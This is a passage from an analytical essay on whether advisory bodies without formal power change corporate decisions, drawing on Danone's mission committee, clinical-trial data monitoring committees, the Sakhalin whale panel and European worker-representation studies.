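Danone, the food company, is the best-known test of the model. In June 2020, under its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, it became the first company in France's main share index to adopt the status. Its board of directors appointed the mission committee, made up mainly of people from international and non-governmental organisations, according to Danone's *Es gibt Grund zum Feiern*. Within months, two activist investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, were pressing for a change of leadership. They complained that Danone was performing worse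 than Nestlé and Unilever (Petit, 2023, *Affaire Danone*). On 15 March 2021, Danone announced that the board had decided Faber would step down (Danone, 2021).

The committee could ask for documents, question whether the company was still following its mission, and put its conclusions to shareholders. It could not block or delay the dismissal or choose a successor. It had also barely begun its work. In May 2021, its chair, Pascal Lamy, said that it had just released its first report, according to Danone.

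Yet Danone kept its mission after Faber left. In a newspaper article translated in Université de Montpellier's *Activist funds & « Entreprise à missions »*, the researchers Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin explained why this was likely. A board can dismiss a chief executive without notice or a reason, but a company can drop its mission-driven status only if shareholders approve by a two-thirds vote. The committee still exists, and Danone published its latest report in April 2026.

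It is harder to say how much credit the committee deserves. Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues interviewed committee members and managers, including Lamy and Faber, for *The emergence of multipolar corporate governance* (2022). They concluded that the committee had kept the company committed to its mission through the crisis and had begun to act as a check on the board in matters affecting the mission. But the interviewees were partly judging their own work, and the two-thirds rule alone might have protected the mission. It also isn't clear that the mission was under attack. The funds said they supported it, and some of the criticism of Faber inside the company was that he managed in an authoritarian way.

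Danone's job cuts would make a better test than the dismissal. In November 2020 the company announced a plan to cut about 2,000 jobs, five months after adopting a mission that included giving employees the chance to influence its decisions. If the committee had got that plan changed, it would have been a clear example of a company following advice even when doing so was expensive. Levillain and colleagues credit the committee with persistence and a new way of holding the company to account, which are real achievements but required Danone to give up less.

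Other research on these committees describes a quieter influence. Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025), in *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission*, found that the committees question whether managers' decisions fit the mission and encourage the company to reconsider options it had ruled out, rather than representing stakeholders. Levillain, Segrestin and Lévêque (2023), in *Toward “Generative” Corporate Governance for Responsible Innovation*, reached a similar view after seven years of participant observation in one medium-sized company's committee. A committee that gets managers to look for alternatives could well uncover benefits they had missed. However, the researchers are not neutral, since several of them helped develop the idea of the mission-driven company.

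### Willing companies and their boards

Case studies can't establish how much advisory boards change corporate decisions on average. Statistical studies might, but most of those on sustainability committees cover committees of directors, who can vote on company policy, so they are a poor guide to the influence of outsiders who can't.

Willing companies are also more likely to set up outside boards, which can badly distort a simple comparison. Suppose there are 200 chemical plants. Half have managers who are keen to reduce pollution and will cut it by 8% whatever happens, and the other half will cut it by 2%. Panels have no effect at all, but keen managers like them:

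| | Plants with a panel | Plants without a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Keen managers (8% cut) | 80 | 20 |
| Reluctant managers (2% cut) | 20 | 80 |
| Average cut | 6.8% | 3.2% |

Plants with panels appear to do more than twice as well. A researcher could adjust for each plant's size, products and past emissions, but these don't fully capture how keen its manager is. Comparing each plant before and after it set up a panel accounts for differences between plants that never change, but this method fails if a new manager brings in both a panel and better filters.

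The chemical survey has a milder form of this problem. Members rated a panel as more effective when the plant manager was strongly committed to it. Perhaps commitment lets a panel achieve more, or perhaps committed managers would have made the same changes without a panel and the panel got the credit. If the second explanation is right, even the survey's modest environmental results overstate what panels did.

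A better comparison needs a rule that gives some companies a board for reasons unrelated to their enthusiasm. French law comes close, because it requires mission-driven companies with 50 or more employees to have a committee that monitors the mission, while smaller ones may appoint a single person instead. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold, using independent verifiers' opinions on whether each met its objectives. Other French employment rules also change at 50 employees, and companies write their own objectives, some of which are no doubt easy to meet. Even so, this would be more informative than comparing companies that chose to have a board with those that didn't.

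Chess and Purcell (1999), in *Public participation and the environment*, reviewed studies of public meetings, workshops and community advisory committees, and concluded that the form of participation did not determine whether it succeeded. This counts against the view that advisory bodies are bound to fail, as well as the view that another format would succeed because of its structure alone.

### Failures make the news

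Defenders of advisory boards reply that the evidence is lopsided, because journalists report when a company closes a council by email but not when an adviser talks a plant manager out of a bad idea. A collection of famous failures therefore doesn't show how often boards fail.

This argument works well against the Twitter example but less well against the chemical survey, because Lynn and colleagues questioned people on panels that were still operating instead of collecting scandals. If anything, such a survey makes panels look more influential than they are, because it leaves out those that companies have already closed. The survey could still have missed plans that managers quietly dropped.

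Members' satisfaction is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. EPA describes a group at Lucent, a maker of telecommunications equipment, whose environmental activists had expected to be manipulated. One had feared "another dog-and-pony show" but came to believe that the company was honest about wanting to reduce its environmental impact. Lucent may have deserved that trust, but a critic whom a company had co-opted would probably say much the same. To judge the group's influence, we would need to know what Lucent did differently after the meetings.

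## The case that advice can carry weight without formal power

Defenders of advisory-only boards accept most of the sceptics' claims about a company's powers over its advisers. But they argue that the company's freedom to reject advice is of little use if someone it depends on trusts the adviser.

On this view, the sceptics underestimate *r*, the cost of refusing a recommendation. Suppose the manufacturer with the pollution board has a £50 million loan that its bank will renew only if the board is satisfied. The company could lose the loan if it refuses to buy the £2 million filter, so it will probably buy the filter even though the board has no vote.

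Data monitoring committees in clinical trials and a panel of whale scientists off the Russian island of Sakhalin come closest to this description.

### Committees that see the results first

A company testing a new drug often doesn't know what effect the drug is having until the trial ends. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so their hopes can't affect the results. But the drug could also be killing people without anyone running the trial noticing.

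The sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or institution responsible for it, can set up a data monitoring committee of independent experts. While the trial is still running, the members see unblinded results, which show how each treatment group is doing. They then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, dates such committees to the 1960s in *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*.

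Suppose 2,000 patients join a trial and half of them take the drug. After a year the sponsor knows that 60 patients have died, about as many as it expected. The committee knows that 42 of them were taking the drug and 18 the placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000. When the committee recommends stopping, the sponsor is in a poor position to argue because it hasn't seen the split, and if its staff ask to see it they may ruin the trial by unblinding themselves.

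The committee also works under a charter, which normally sets out who the members are, how often they meet, which data they see and what sort of result would lead them to recommend stopping. Because the sponsor agrees to the charter before there are any results, it can't easily complain later that the committee used the wrong test. Charters have been getting longer and more detailed, according to Morgan Lewis' summary of the views of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

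Members of a data monitoring committee (DMC) often need to know both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, since patients may reasonably accept a risk from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, by the trial-services company Cytel, quotes the European regulator's guideline on this point.

Regulators mostly don't require trial sponsors to have data monitoring committees. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that FDA rules require one only for research on emergency treatment of patients who cannot give consent. For other trials the agency offers guidance, and its *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* states that sponsors may take a different approach if it meets the legal requirements. In February 2024 the agency published a draft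 replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*.

Sponsors use the committees more and more anyway, probably because they need the regulator to believe their results and approve the drug. A sponsor that carried on after its own experts told it to stop would have to explain why to the regulator, and to the doctors and ethics committees whose cooperation it needs. If patients died in the meantime, it might also have to explain its decision in court.

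It is much harder to establish how often sponsors refuse, because committees usually give their advice in confidence. A high acceptance rate would also be weak evidence of influence. A sponsor that followed nine recommendations to continue and ignored one to stop would have accepted 90% of the committee's advice, despite ignoring it the one time it mattered. The belief that sponsors rarely defy these committees therefore rests more on the incentives than on a count of cases.

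One public dispute shows how a committee can make trouble for a sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and US health agencies that it was concerned the announcement might have relied on outdated data, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made that concern public. Later that week AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The dispute was about an announcement rather than advice to stop a trial, but the committee got the company's attention by raising its concern with an influential agency.

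The committee also has more influence over stopping a trial than over continuing one. It can make it very hard for a sponsor to continue, but it can't make a sponsor that has run out of money or interest keep going.

### A pipeline through a feeding ground

In 2004 Sakhalin Energy, an oil and gas company then majority-owned by Shell, was planning to build a platform near the western gray whale's summer feeding ground and run a pipeline through it. Scientists estimated that only about 115 of the whales were left there. The company needed loans, so campaigners lobbied the banks and floated an artificial whale on the Thames in London. *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel* (2016), which the conservation body IUCN published with two campaign groups, credits this pressure with adding conditions to the loan agreement to protect the whales.

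Before the lenders committed, Sakhalin Energy asked IUCN to convene a panel of independent scientists. The panel recommended a different route for the pipeline, and in 2005 the company moved it. Reeves, Donovan and Weller (2022), in *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*, call the rerouting perhaps the most tangible achievement of the whole process and say it came at considerable expense. They were members of the later panel, so they were partly judging their own work, but the basic facts are not in doubt.

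This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the company changed its plan, at a cost, after the scientists objected. The campaigners and potential lenders deserve some of the credit, since without them there would have been no panel and the company would have had much less reason to listen to one. But the scientists, unlike the lenders, could tell the oil company where to put a pipeline so that it disturbed fewer whales.

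The lenders then made a permanent panel part of the loan conditions. The Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel began work in 2006, with eight to 12 scientists at a time. Sakhalin Energy paid for it and IUCN ran it. The company had to follow the panel's recommendations or explain why it hadn't, and IUCN published both the advice and the company's responses. Meta later accepted a similar duty to respond to its Oversight Board.

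### What happened to 595 recommendations

The panel kept a record of what became of each recommendation, including those of the groups that came before it. Turner (2009), in *Evaluation of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*, counted the early ones, and the outside evaluators who wrote IUCN's *Independent Evaluation of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP)* (2018) counted them again:

| Status | December 2008 | 2018 |
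|---|---|---|
| Carried out or resolved satisfactorily | 77 | 302 |
| Rejected, or no longer relevant before anyone had dealt with it satisfactorily | 34 | 104 |
| Replaced by later advice | 113 | up to 162 |
| Still open | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 292 | 595 |

Excluding recommendations that were still open or had been replaced, the satisfactory share was 69% in 2008 and 74% in 2018. These figures are more trustworthy than most acceptance rates because the panel, not the company, judged whether the response was good enough. They still don't measure influence, and about a quarter of the 595 recommendations were addressed to someone other than the company.

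A 2016 news report, *Deal with oil giant helps near-extinct whale recover*, gave a higher figure, citing experts who said that the company had followed 90% of the panel's recommendations. Panorama's *Science-based evidence steers industry action on whale conservation* records the original claim, which was that 90% had been "implemented or superseded by subsequent advice". That total would include recommendations that the panel had to rewrite because they had not been acted on. Even with superseded recommendations included, the 2018 figures give at most 78%.

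IUCN's evaluators warned that some recommendations mattered far more than others. Several of the larger requests concerned seismic surveys, in which ships fire airguns to map the rock under the sea. The noise can disturb or injure whales.

| Year | Advice | What Sakhalin Energy did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Move the pipeline | Moved it |
| 2007 | Adopt strict limits on construction noise | Refused |
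| 2009 | Delay a large seismic survey | Delayed it until 2010 |
| 2015 | Delay a seismic survey until 2016 | Went ahead with modest changes |
| 2018 | Make every effort to monitor noise during a survey | Said it could not, after a ministry refused the permit |
| 2005–2018 | Study the whales' food supply | Left most of the requests unmet |

In 2007 Sakhalin Energy said the noise limits were "not technically feasible", according to Scoop's *Concern over impact of noise on whales*. The 2018 case is less clear because Russia's Ministry of Education and Science had refused the permit without giving a reason. The company offered extra precautions instead. Some of the evaluators' interviewees doubted that it had tried hard enough to get the decision reversed, while others thought the military was behind the refusal and nothing could have been done.

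The two requests for a delay are the most useful comparison because the panel gave similar advice in 2009 and 2015, under the same kind of loan condition, and got opposite results. Turner (2014), in *Evaluation of the Western Grey Whale Advisory Panel*, described relations between the company, IUCN and the panel as virtually dysfunctional in some cases, and the panel held no full meeting between May 2013 and September 2014. Sakhalin Energy then sent its information so late that IUCN cancelled a formal meeting in 2015. Exxon was also planning a survey in the same area that summer. The loan condition required the company to set up a panel but did not ensure that the company cooperated with it.

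Things went better when scientists and company staff worked on a problem together, which they did in task forces that sent their conclusions to the full panel for approval. Before the 2018 survey, one task force considered how close a whale could come before the airguns had to stop. A longer distance protects each whale better but interrupts the survey more often, which prolongs it into the season when more whales have arrived. The task force settled on one kilometre, and the panel and the Russian authorities approved it. IUCN's evaluators thought that without these groups the panel's meetings could seem like an antagonistic examination of the company.

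The whale panel was advisory and had no managers among its members, but some of its best work came from groups that operated much like joint committees. This makes the panel hard to use as a simple argument against joint committees.

### The company next door

Exxon Neftegas was developing oil and gas in the same waters as Sakhalin Energy. It didn't need public finance, so no lender made it accept a panel, and it never formally joined. Its conduct therefore gives a rough idea of what Sakhalin Energy might have done without a panel.

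The evaluators found two main differences. In 2015 Exxon stopped its airguns only when a whale came within 500 metres, while Sakhalin Energy used two kilometres. But the Russian government had imposed the two-kilometre zone, and Sakhalin Energy would otherwise have used one kilometre, so the panel can take credit for at most one kilometre. The second, more telling difference is that in 2016 Exxon built a pier inside a lagoon next to the feeding ground without submitting its plans for protecting the whales to independent review. The panel published a statement of "extreme concern", but the evaluators found no evidence that it had any effect. Exxon told critics that it had considered campaigners' concerns and had spent over $40 million on monitoring whales.

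On many other issues the two companies' practices appeared similar. This could mean that the panel made little difference, but Exxon seems to have copied some of what Sakhalin Energy had learned from the panel. One person told the evaluators that Exxon's precautions in 2015 followed the pattern of Sakhalin Energy's in 2010. If so, the comparison understates the panel's influence.

The number of whales grew, but the people interviewed agreed that nobody could tell whether the panel had helped or whether there would have been even more whales without the oil industry.

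### When refusing advice becomes expensive

Four conditions could explain why a company would follow these advisers when it might ignore others. The two cases share fewer of them than one might expect:

| Condition | Data monitoring committee | Whale panel |
|---|---|---|
| Information the company lacks | Yes, the unblinded results | Partly: scientific expertise and independent whale counts |
| A narrow question | Yes | Mostly |
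| Published advice | Usually not while the trial is running | Yes, with the company's answers |
| An outsider who listens | Regulators, doctors and ethics committees | Lenders and campaigners |

An advisory board's influence depends partly on its access to information. A monitoring committee that lost access to the unblinded results would lose most of its influence, because the sponsor's own doctors could then claim to know as much as its members did. The whale panel always had weaker access. Sakhalin Energy held the details of its own operations, and much of the research came from a joint programme with Exxon, which could object to sharing it. In 2015 the panel couldn't properly assess the company's changes to its plans for protecting the whales, so its advice to wait a year was only a call for caution, which is easier to reject than a specific finding of harm.

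Advice seems to carry more weight when the question is narrow. Doctors and statisticians are qualified to judge whether a trial should continue, but if they started telling the sponsor which diseases to work on, a regulator would have little reason to back them. The whale panel's record fits this loosely. People who took part rated the company's response to advice on ships and whale-spotters at 7.9 out of 10, and on environmental monitoring, which included the open-ended research on food, at 6.9. But only 46 people answered the survey, and the research would also have been a long-term expense, which may explain the lower rating. Turner (2011), in *Evaluation of the Western Grey Whale Advisory Panel*, had noticed the company's growing impatience with anything that looked like science for its own sake.

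Advice doesn't have to be published to carry weight, since monitoring committees have influence without publishing theirs during a trial. Publishing it isn't enough either, as the panel made public statements in 2015, 2016 and 2018 and each time failed to get the main thing it asked for. Publishing advice probably helps most when a lender or regulator would not otherwise hear of it.

Advice carries more weight when an outsider the company must satisfy, such as a lender, listens to the board. The evidence for this condition is better than for the others, because pressure from lenders varied between companies and over time. Exxon had no lender to satisfy and stayed out. Sakhalin Energy moved its pipeline while it was still looking for money. By early 2009 it had secured its construction finance, and Turner judged that the panel's leverage was "no longer strong". Lenders could in theory cancel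 their funding, but few people expected them to do so except for an outrageous breach. By December 2008, the company had not acted on most of the recommendations from the panel's April meeting, although it blamed internal difficulties, and matters improved afterwards.

The lenders' interest mattered less as time went on. They sent observers, but seldom spoke up and rarely, if ever, settled a dispute. They didn't regularly review the panel's budget, which peaked in 2010 and was back to its 2006 level by 2018. From 2011 the panel normally met once a year instead of twice. Sakhalin Energy couldn't simply close the panel while the loan lasted, but it could reduce the panel's funding.

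The company expected to repay its loans by 2021. Many people interviewed in 2018 thought it would then stop paying for the panel, and members rated their confidence that it would keep up its best practices at only 3.8 out of 10. The panel ended in March 2022, when the company's contract with IUCN expired. Russia had invaded Ukraine the month before, and Shell was pulling out of Russia. According to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel (WGWAP) Archive* (2024), IUCN removed all the panel's work from its website straight after the invasion and never released the report of its last meeting. The end of the loan and the war may both have played a part, so the panel's closure is not a clean test of what happens when the lenders leave.

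Losing the outside listener would probably end most of the influence in both cases, though gradually. Losing the information would do the same for a monitoring committee and badly weaken a panel like the one at Sakhalin. The other two conditions seem helpful but not essential.

### Whether borrowed power counts

Sceptics reasonably reply that if a company obeys its advisers because a bank or regulator might punish it, the bank or regulator has the power and the board is advisory in name only.

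Sakhalin Energy was not entirely free to reject the permanent whale panel's advice, because its loan conditions required it to carry out "all reasonable recommendations" that complied with Russian law. Turner reported in 2014 that other companies would not join a process that insisted on compliance in all but exceptional circumstances, so they evidently didn't regard the advice as harmless.

In practice, though, Sakhalin Energy refused major recommendations and kept its loans. The scientists who got the pipeline moved had even less formal power, since they worked before the lenders made a panel part of the loan. A monitoring committee can't order a sponsor to stop either. A company could reject advice from any of these bodies, but the consequences of doing so were sometimes too serious.

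The advisers also deserve some of the credit, along with the bank or regulator. A lender with no whale scientists can grant or refuse financing, but it can't easily tell which of a company's precautions are worthless. IUCN's evaluators concluded that companies need outside pressure before they will take part in such a panel. Reeves and colleagues add that lenders who required independent review made possible conservation work that the company might not otherwise have pursued. On this view, the advisers decide how to use the pressure that the outsider supplies.

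A board still counts as advisory when someone important listens to it. Otherwise, the claim that advisory boards change little would be true by definition, and useless to a company or campaigner deciding how to set one up. The whale panel and the monitoring committees are good evidence that outsiders without a vote can affect expensive decisions. But lenders or regulators could also press a company to listen to a joint committee of outsiders and managers, so these cases don't show whether the same outsiders would have achieved more on such a committee with the same backing.

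## Whether seats or rights produce the influence: evidence from worker representation

Worker representation comes closer to a proper test of the influence gap than the whale panel or the monitoring committees do. Some European laws required worker representatives in companies above a certain size, or founded before a certain date, and exempted very similar companies. Researchers can compare the two groups to estimate what companies would have done without the representatives.

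The bodies also differ in useful ways. Some put workers and managers in the same meetings but give the workers no power to stop anything, and others do the opposite:

| Body | Who sits on it | What the workers' side can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Works Council | Workers' representatives, who meet central management | Give an opinion |
| British joint safety committee | Workers and managers | Mostly advise |
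| Finnish management team with a worker member | Managers and workers | Speak, but almost never vote |
| German works council | Workers only | Block some decisions about working conditions |
| German supervisory board | Workers and shareholders' representatives | Vote, but shareholders can outvote them |

The safety committees and management teams should change company decisions more than the German works councils do if sitting with managers matters more than the power to block decisions, and less if the power to block matters more.

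### Consultation that comes too late

In January 1993 Hoover's managers told the unions at a factory in Scotland that it would close unless they signed a new agreement. The agreement froze pay for about a year, lengthened the working week and let the company dismiss anyone who took industrial action. If the unions signed, Hoover would close a factory in France instead. The outrage helped break a deadlock over an old proposal, as De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski recount in *Is there more than coffee for European Works Councils?* (2020), and in 1994 the EU created the European Works Council. Each council consists of workers' representatives from different countries, whom central management must inform and consult about cross-border plans. About 1,000 companies have one.

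The European Trade Union Institute, where De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski worked, surveyed more than 1,600 representatives from over 350 councils. Only one in five thought management generally informed or consulted them before making the final decision. The representatives were more satisfied than those surveyed about ten years earlier. Even so, the two researchers suggested, admitting they were exaggerating slightly, that coffee with representatives from other countries mattered more than the conversation with management.

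Employers are more positive. HR Policy Global, which represents large employers, reported that 70% of companies found their council constructive or very constructive. But a company might well give that rating to a council that never obstructed its decisions.

Representatives also rated their councils highly in a survey for the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024). About 70% called their council useful or very useful for involvement in decisions, while 30% of managers said it was no use for that purpose. Influence is hard to infer from these ratings. The Commission warned that selection bias and inaccurate self-reporting affected some of its main sources. It also judged effectiveness by whether the conditions for dialogue existed, rather than by how often companies' decisions matched the councils' opinions.

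The Commission blamed much of the trouble on two gaps in the law. The law did not clearly require companies to consult the council before deciding, and it did not require them to answer the council's opinion. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) closes both gaps. Management still makes the decision, but representatives who give their opinion within a reasonable time are entitled to a reasoned written reply before management adopts it. Companies that break the rules on information and consultation face fines that reflect their turnover, or equally dissuasive penalties.

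This duty to respond is stricter than what most advisory boards are owed, because the company must answer while it can still change its decision. It should also make a useful test, since the councils' membership will stay much the same while their rights improve. The results are some years off, however. According to Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the new European Works Council Directive* (2025), countries have until 1 January 2028 to write the rules into national law, and most companies then have another year before the rules bind them.

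### A safety result that did not hold up

The evidence for British joint safety committees once seemed much stronger. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 national survey to compare injuries at manufacturing sites with different safety arrangements. They estimated that sites where unions chose all the worker members of the safety committee had about half as many injuries as sites where management handled safety alone. Government agencies quoted the result in support of worker involvement, and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, presents the study as evidence in *The Union Effect*.

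Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the result from the same survey and found much smaller differences:

| Who handles safety | Injuries per 1,000 employees, original estimate | Injuries per 1,000 employees, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
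| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage of a fully union-chosen committee fell from 5.7 injuries per 1,000 employees to 0.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original model had 42 variables for only 432 sites, so some categories contained only a few sites, and reclassifying a few was enough to change the results. Even the original estimates don't match union power closely, since committees with no union-chosen members appeared to do better than committees with some.

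Nichols and colleagues then grouped all the joint arrangements. In the 1990 data, workplaces with joint arrangements had 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees and those without had 3.4, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A 1998 survey showed a difference of 0.7 on a base of 16.3, which was further from significance.

A simple comparison might also hide a real benefit. In 1990 only workplaces with a union had the right to call for a safety committee, and Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Committees would then be more common in dangerous factories and look less effective than they are. Tasiran, Nichols and Walters (2007), in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*, noted that studies sometimes associate unions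 with danger instead of safety, perhaps for this reason.

When Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this in the 1998 data, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 36 without. That would be a large effect, but the correction used average pay, which may itself be related to how dangerous the work is, and their other tests gave less clear results.

The most relevant comparison for shared membership is between a joint committee and a worker representative without one. The replication's figures are 4.5 injuries for fully union-chosen committees and 4.4 for lone representatives, which suggests that the committee added nothing. However, the coefficient printed for lone representatives has the opposite sign, which would make their figure about 5.9, and only 49 sites had lone representatives. Nichols and colleagues concluded that companies should not leave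 safety to management alone, but that the data could not support a more precise conclusion about which arrangement works best.

They also pointed out that the survey omitted questions such as whether a committee had any money to spend, whether managers recognised it as a place to negotiate, and whether it was peripheral to how the company was run.

### Works councils that can refuse

A German works council has no managers on it. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that workers in any establishment with at least five employees may elect a council, which shares decisions with the employer on working hours, leave schedules, staff monitoring and dismissal procedures. About 40% of German workers have one.

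Suppose a factory manager wants to move the early shift from six o'clock to five. A worker on a joint committee without decision rights can explain that the first bus arrives at half past five, but the manager can go ahead anyway. A works council can withhold its agreement, so the manager has to deal with the bus problem first. The council therefore has influence over the shift without sitting on a joint committee with managers first. However, its strongest powers cover what Hansen and Spitzeck would call operational issues, and it has no similar veto over which products the company makes.

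Surveys offer some support for the view that such rights matter. In 2013 the European Company Survey asked representatives how much they had influenced the last major decision at their workplace. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) points out that Germany and Sweden, where representatives have real powers, came near the top, and Finland, where they have few, came near the bottom. But Turkey and Bulgaria scored higher than Germany, and Denmark, which gave workers seats on company boards decades ago, scored about as low as Finland. The answers are also opinions, and the smallest national sample was 41 workplaces.

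Legal rights don't seem to remove the need for willing managers either. *The Shortfall in Formal Employee Participation at the European Workplace* (2018) compared representatives on works councils with those on union bodies. The works council members were less likely to want more involvement, which suggests they already had more of it. But this advantage did not extend to workplaces where representatives considered management uncooperative and untrustworthy.

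Better evidence is scarce because works councils' rights usually take effect alongside other rules. In France, for example, companies above a certain size must have a works council, but stricter dismissal rules begin at the same threshold. Harju and colleagues note that earlier researchers who found harm to firms at that threshold mostly attributed it to the dismissal rules. No comparable study isolates the effect that a works council's power to refuse has on a company's decisions.

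### A third of the seats

Researchers have much better evidence on worker seats on company boards. A large German company has an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the executives, can dismiss them and makes major decisions. Before August 1994, new stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory seats. A reform then dropped this requirement for those founded after 10 August, unless they grew past 500 employees, but kept it for older ones.

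Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared stock corporations founded shortly before the cut-off with those founded shortly after it. Older companies might pay more simply because they are older, so the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. If older limited liability companies paid 3% more than younger ones, for example, only the part of the stock corporations' pay gap above 3% would count as the effect of worker directors.

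The researchers found that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and could rule out an increase of more than about 4%. By comparison, American studies typically estimate that union workers earn 10 to 20% more than others. Pay inequality inside the firms did not change, and neither did workers' share of revenue. Contrary to some economists' predictions, companies with worker directors did not invest less, and they may have used slightly more capital per worker. *Labor in the Boardroom*, the researchers' summary of the study for the Cato Institute, adds that wage effects were no larger in industries where works councils were common, so there was no sign that board seats raised pay more when workers also had stronger rights on the shop floor.

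*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that worker directors in Norway had little if any effect on workers' pay or their protection when the company did badly, after accounting for company size and union membership. The study followed people who changed jobs. Those who moved to companies with worker directors did earn more and have better protection, but these companies were also much larger and more unionised, and such companies pay more anyway. Blandhol and colleagues concluded that workers would not benefit from a law requiring worker seats on boards. Harju and colleagues cite one of the Norwegian estimates as a wage difference of about minus 0.9%.

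The arithmetic of voting probably explains much of this. Suppose a supervisory board has nine members, three of them workers, and needs five votes to act. The workers can change what the shareholder representatives would have decided alone only if two or three of those six side with them. With fewer allies the workers lose, and with four or more the proposal already had a majority among the shareholder representatives. When the shareholder representatives vote together, the workers' votes give them no more influence than speaking at the meeting would.

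Companies with more than 2,000 employees give workers half the board seats, but shareholders keep the tie-breaking vote. Harju and colleagues cite estimates that giving workers half the seats changes wages by anywhere from about minus 3% to plus 7%. These estimates don't suggest that the extra seats reliably raise pay.

Jäger and Schoefer, reviewing research that includes their own, give this lack of formal authority as their first explanation. They also think that European workers often already have a lot of informal influence, and that industry-wide pay agreements and labour laws may deal with many of the problems a worker director would raise. For these last two reasons, a seat could have less effect in Germany than it would elsewhere. France provides a partial check. Its labour relations are more hostile, yet research on board seats introduced there in 2015 found similar results.

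Wages may be a poor measure of worker directors' influence, however, since supervisory boards don't set them. Worker directors have a better chance of affecting plant closures and redundancies. Harju and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that worker directors reduced dismissals in Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. If so, the German and Norwegian wage studies understate how much influence minority seats can give workers.

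### A place on the management team

Finland has produced the best evidence on joint membership without decision rights. A law that took effect in 1991 gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees the right to representation, and let each company and its workers negotiate the form. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on a board or on the management team, and the company chose which. Even then, worker members had no say in choosing managers or setting their pay, or on issues such as wages and strikes.

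Most companies chose an arrangement much like a joint committee. In a March 1992 survey, 70% of companies with representation had put workers on the management team, where fewer than 2% could vote. Some companies had workers on several bodies. Workers on company boards were less common, but they could usually vote.

Harju and colleagues compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. The two groups had been following similar paths. Afterwards, they differed in several ways:

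| Outcome, 1991–1997 | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | Up about 7% |
| Workers leaving involuntarily for unemployment or other non-work | Down about 2 percentage points, or 14% |
| Average wages | Up about 2% |
| Workers moving to other jobs | No clear change |
| Sick leave | No change |
| Profit margin | No change |

The productivity estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 14%. But the law led only about half of the companies just above the threshold to take on representatives, so the effects in that half were presumably about twice as large as those in the table.

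The fall in involuntary departures matters most here, because avoiding layoffs was one of the representatives' main aims and they had no formal power over layoffs. Finland was in a deep recession at the time. Workers who can't see the accounts have little reason to accept a sacrifice when a manager says the company must cut costs, because the manager may be exaggerating. A representative who sees the monthly figures can tell colleagues that the trouble is real and suggest ways to save money without dismissing anyone. Some representatives described working with managers to preserve jobs. It is less clear whether the same thing would happen in a boom.

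In 2020 Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of the representatives with the help of a Finnish union. Fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment, and one said that "everything comes already decided". Between 25 and 40% thought they could improve cooperation, working conditions or staff wellbeing. The survey took place nearly three decades after the layoffs, and only a fifth of the people contacted replied, so the two findings needn't conflict. Members may also not notice when the information they give managers has an influence, since a manager who changes a plan in private doesn't announce who prompted it.

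The Finnish law allowed separate advisory councils as well as joint committees. In later surveys, the companies that negotiated their own arrangement split fairly evenly between seats on the board of directors, seats on the management team and places on other bodies such as those councils. The estimates combine all of these, so they don't prove that joint committees work or show whether a worker on the management team achieved more than one on an advisory council. Comparing the companies directly wouldn't settle this either, because friendlier managers may have offered better seats.

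A later Finnish reform required companies with 20 to 29 employees to have a shop-floor representative from 2008. The representative had some rights to information and consultation but no place on a management body. Harju and colleagues found very small effects on pay, productivity and other outcomes. The difference between the reforms is at best weak support for the influence gap. It may show that a place among the managers matters, but workers in a company of 25 people can usually just talk to the boss. The smallest companies also did not have to grant the full set of rights, and about half had a representative already.

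### What British companies chose

Britain could have supplied the missing comparison. Since 2018, its Corporate Governance Code has offered large listed companies three main ways to hear from their workforce: appointing a director from the workforce, setting up a workforce advisory panel, or giving the task to an existing non-executive director (HSF Kramer, *Corporate governance FRC report on workforce engagement*, 2021). A workforce panel is close to an advisory-only board of employees, while a worker director has a seat and a vote. With enough companies in each group, researchers could at least have seen whether outcomes differed.

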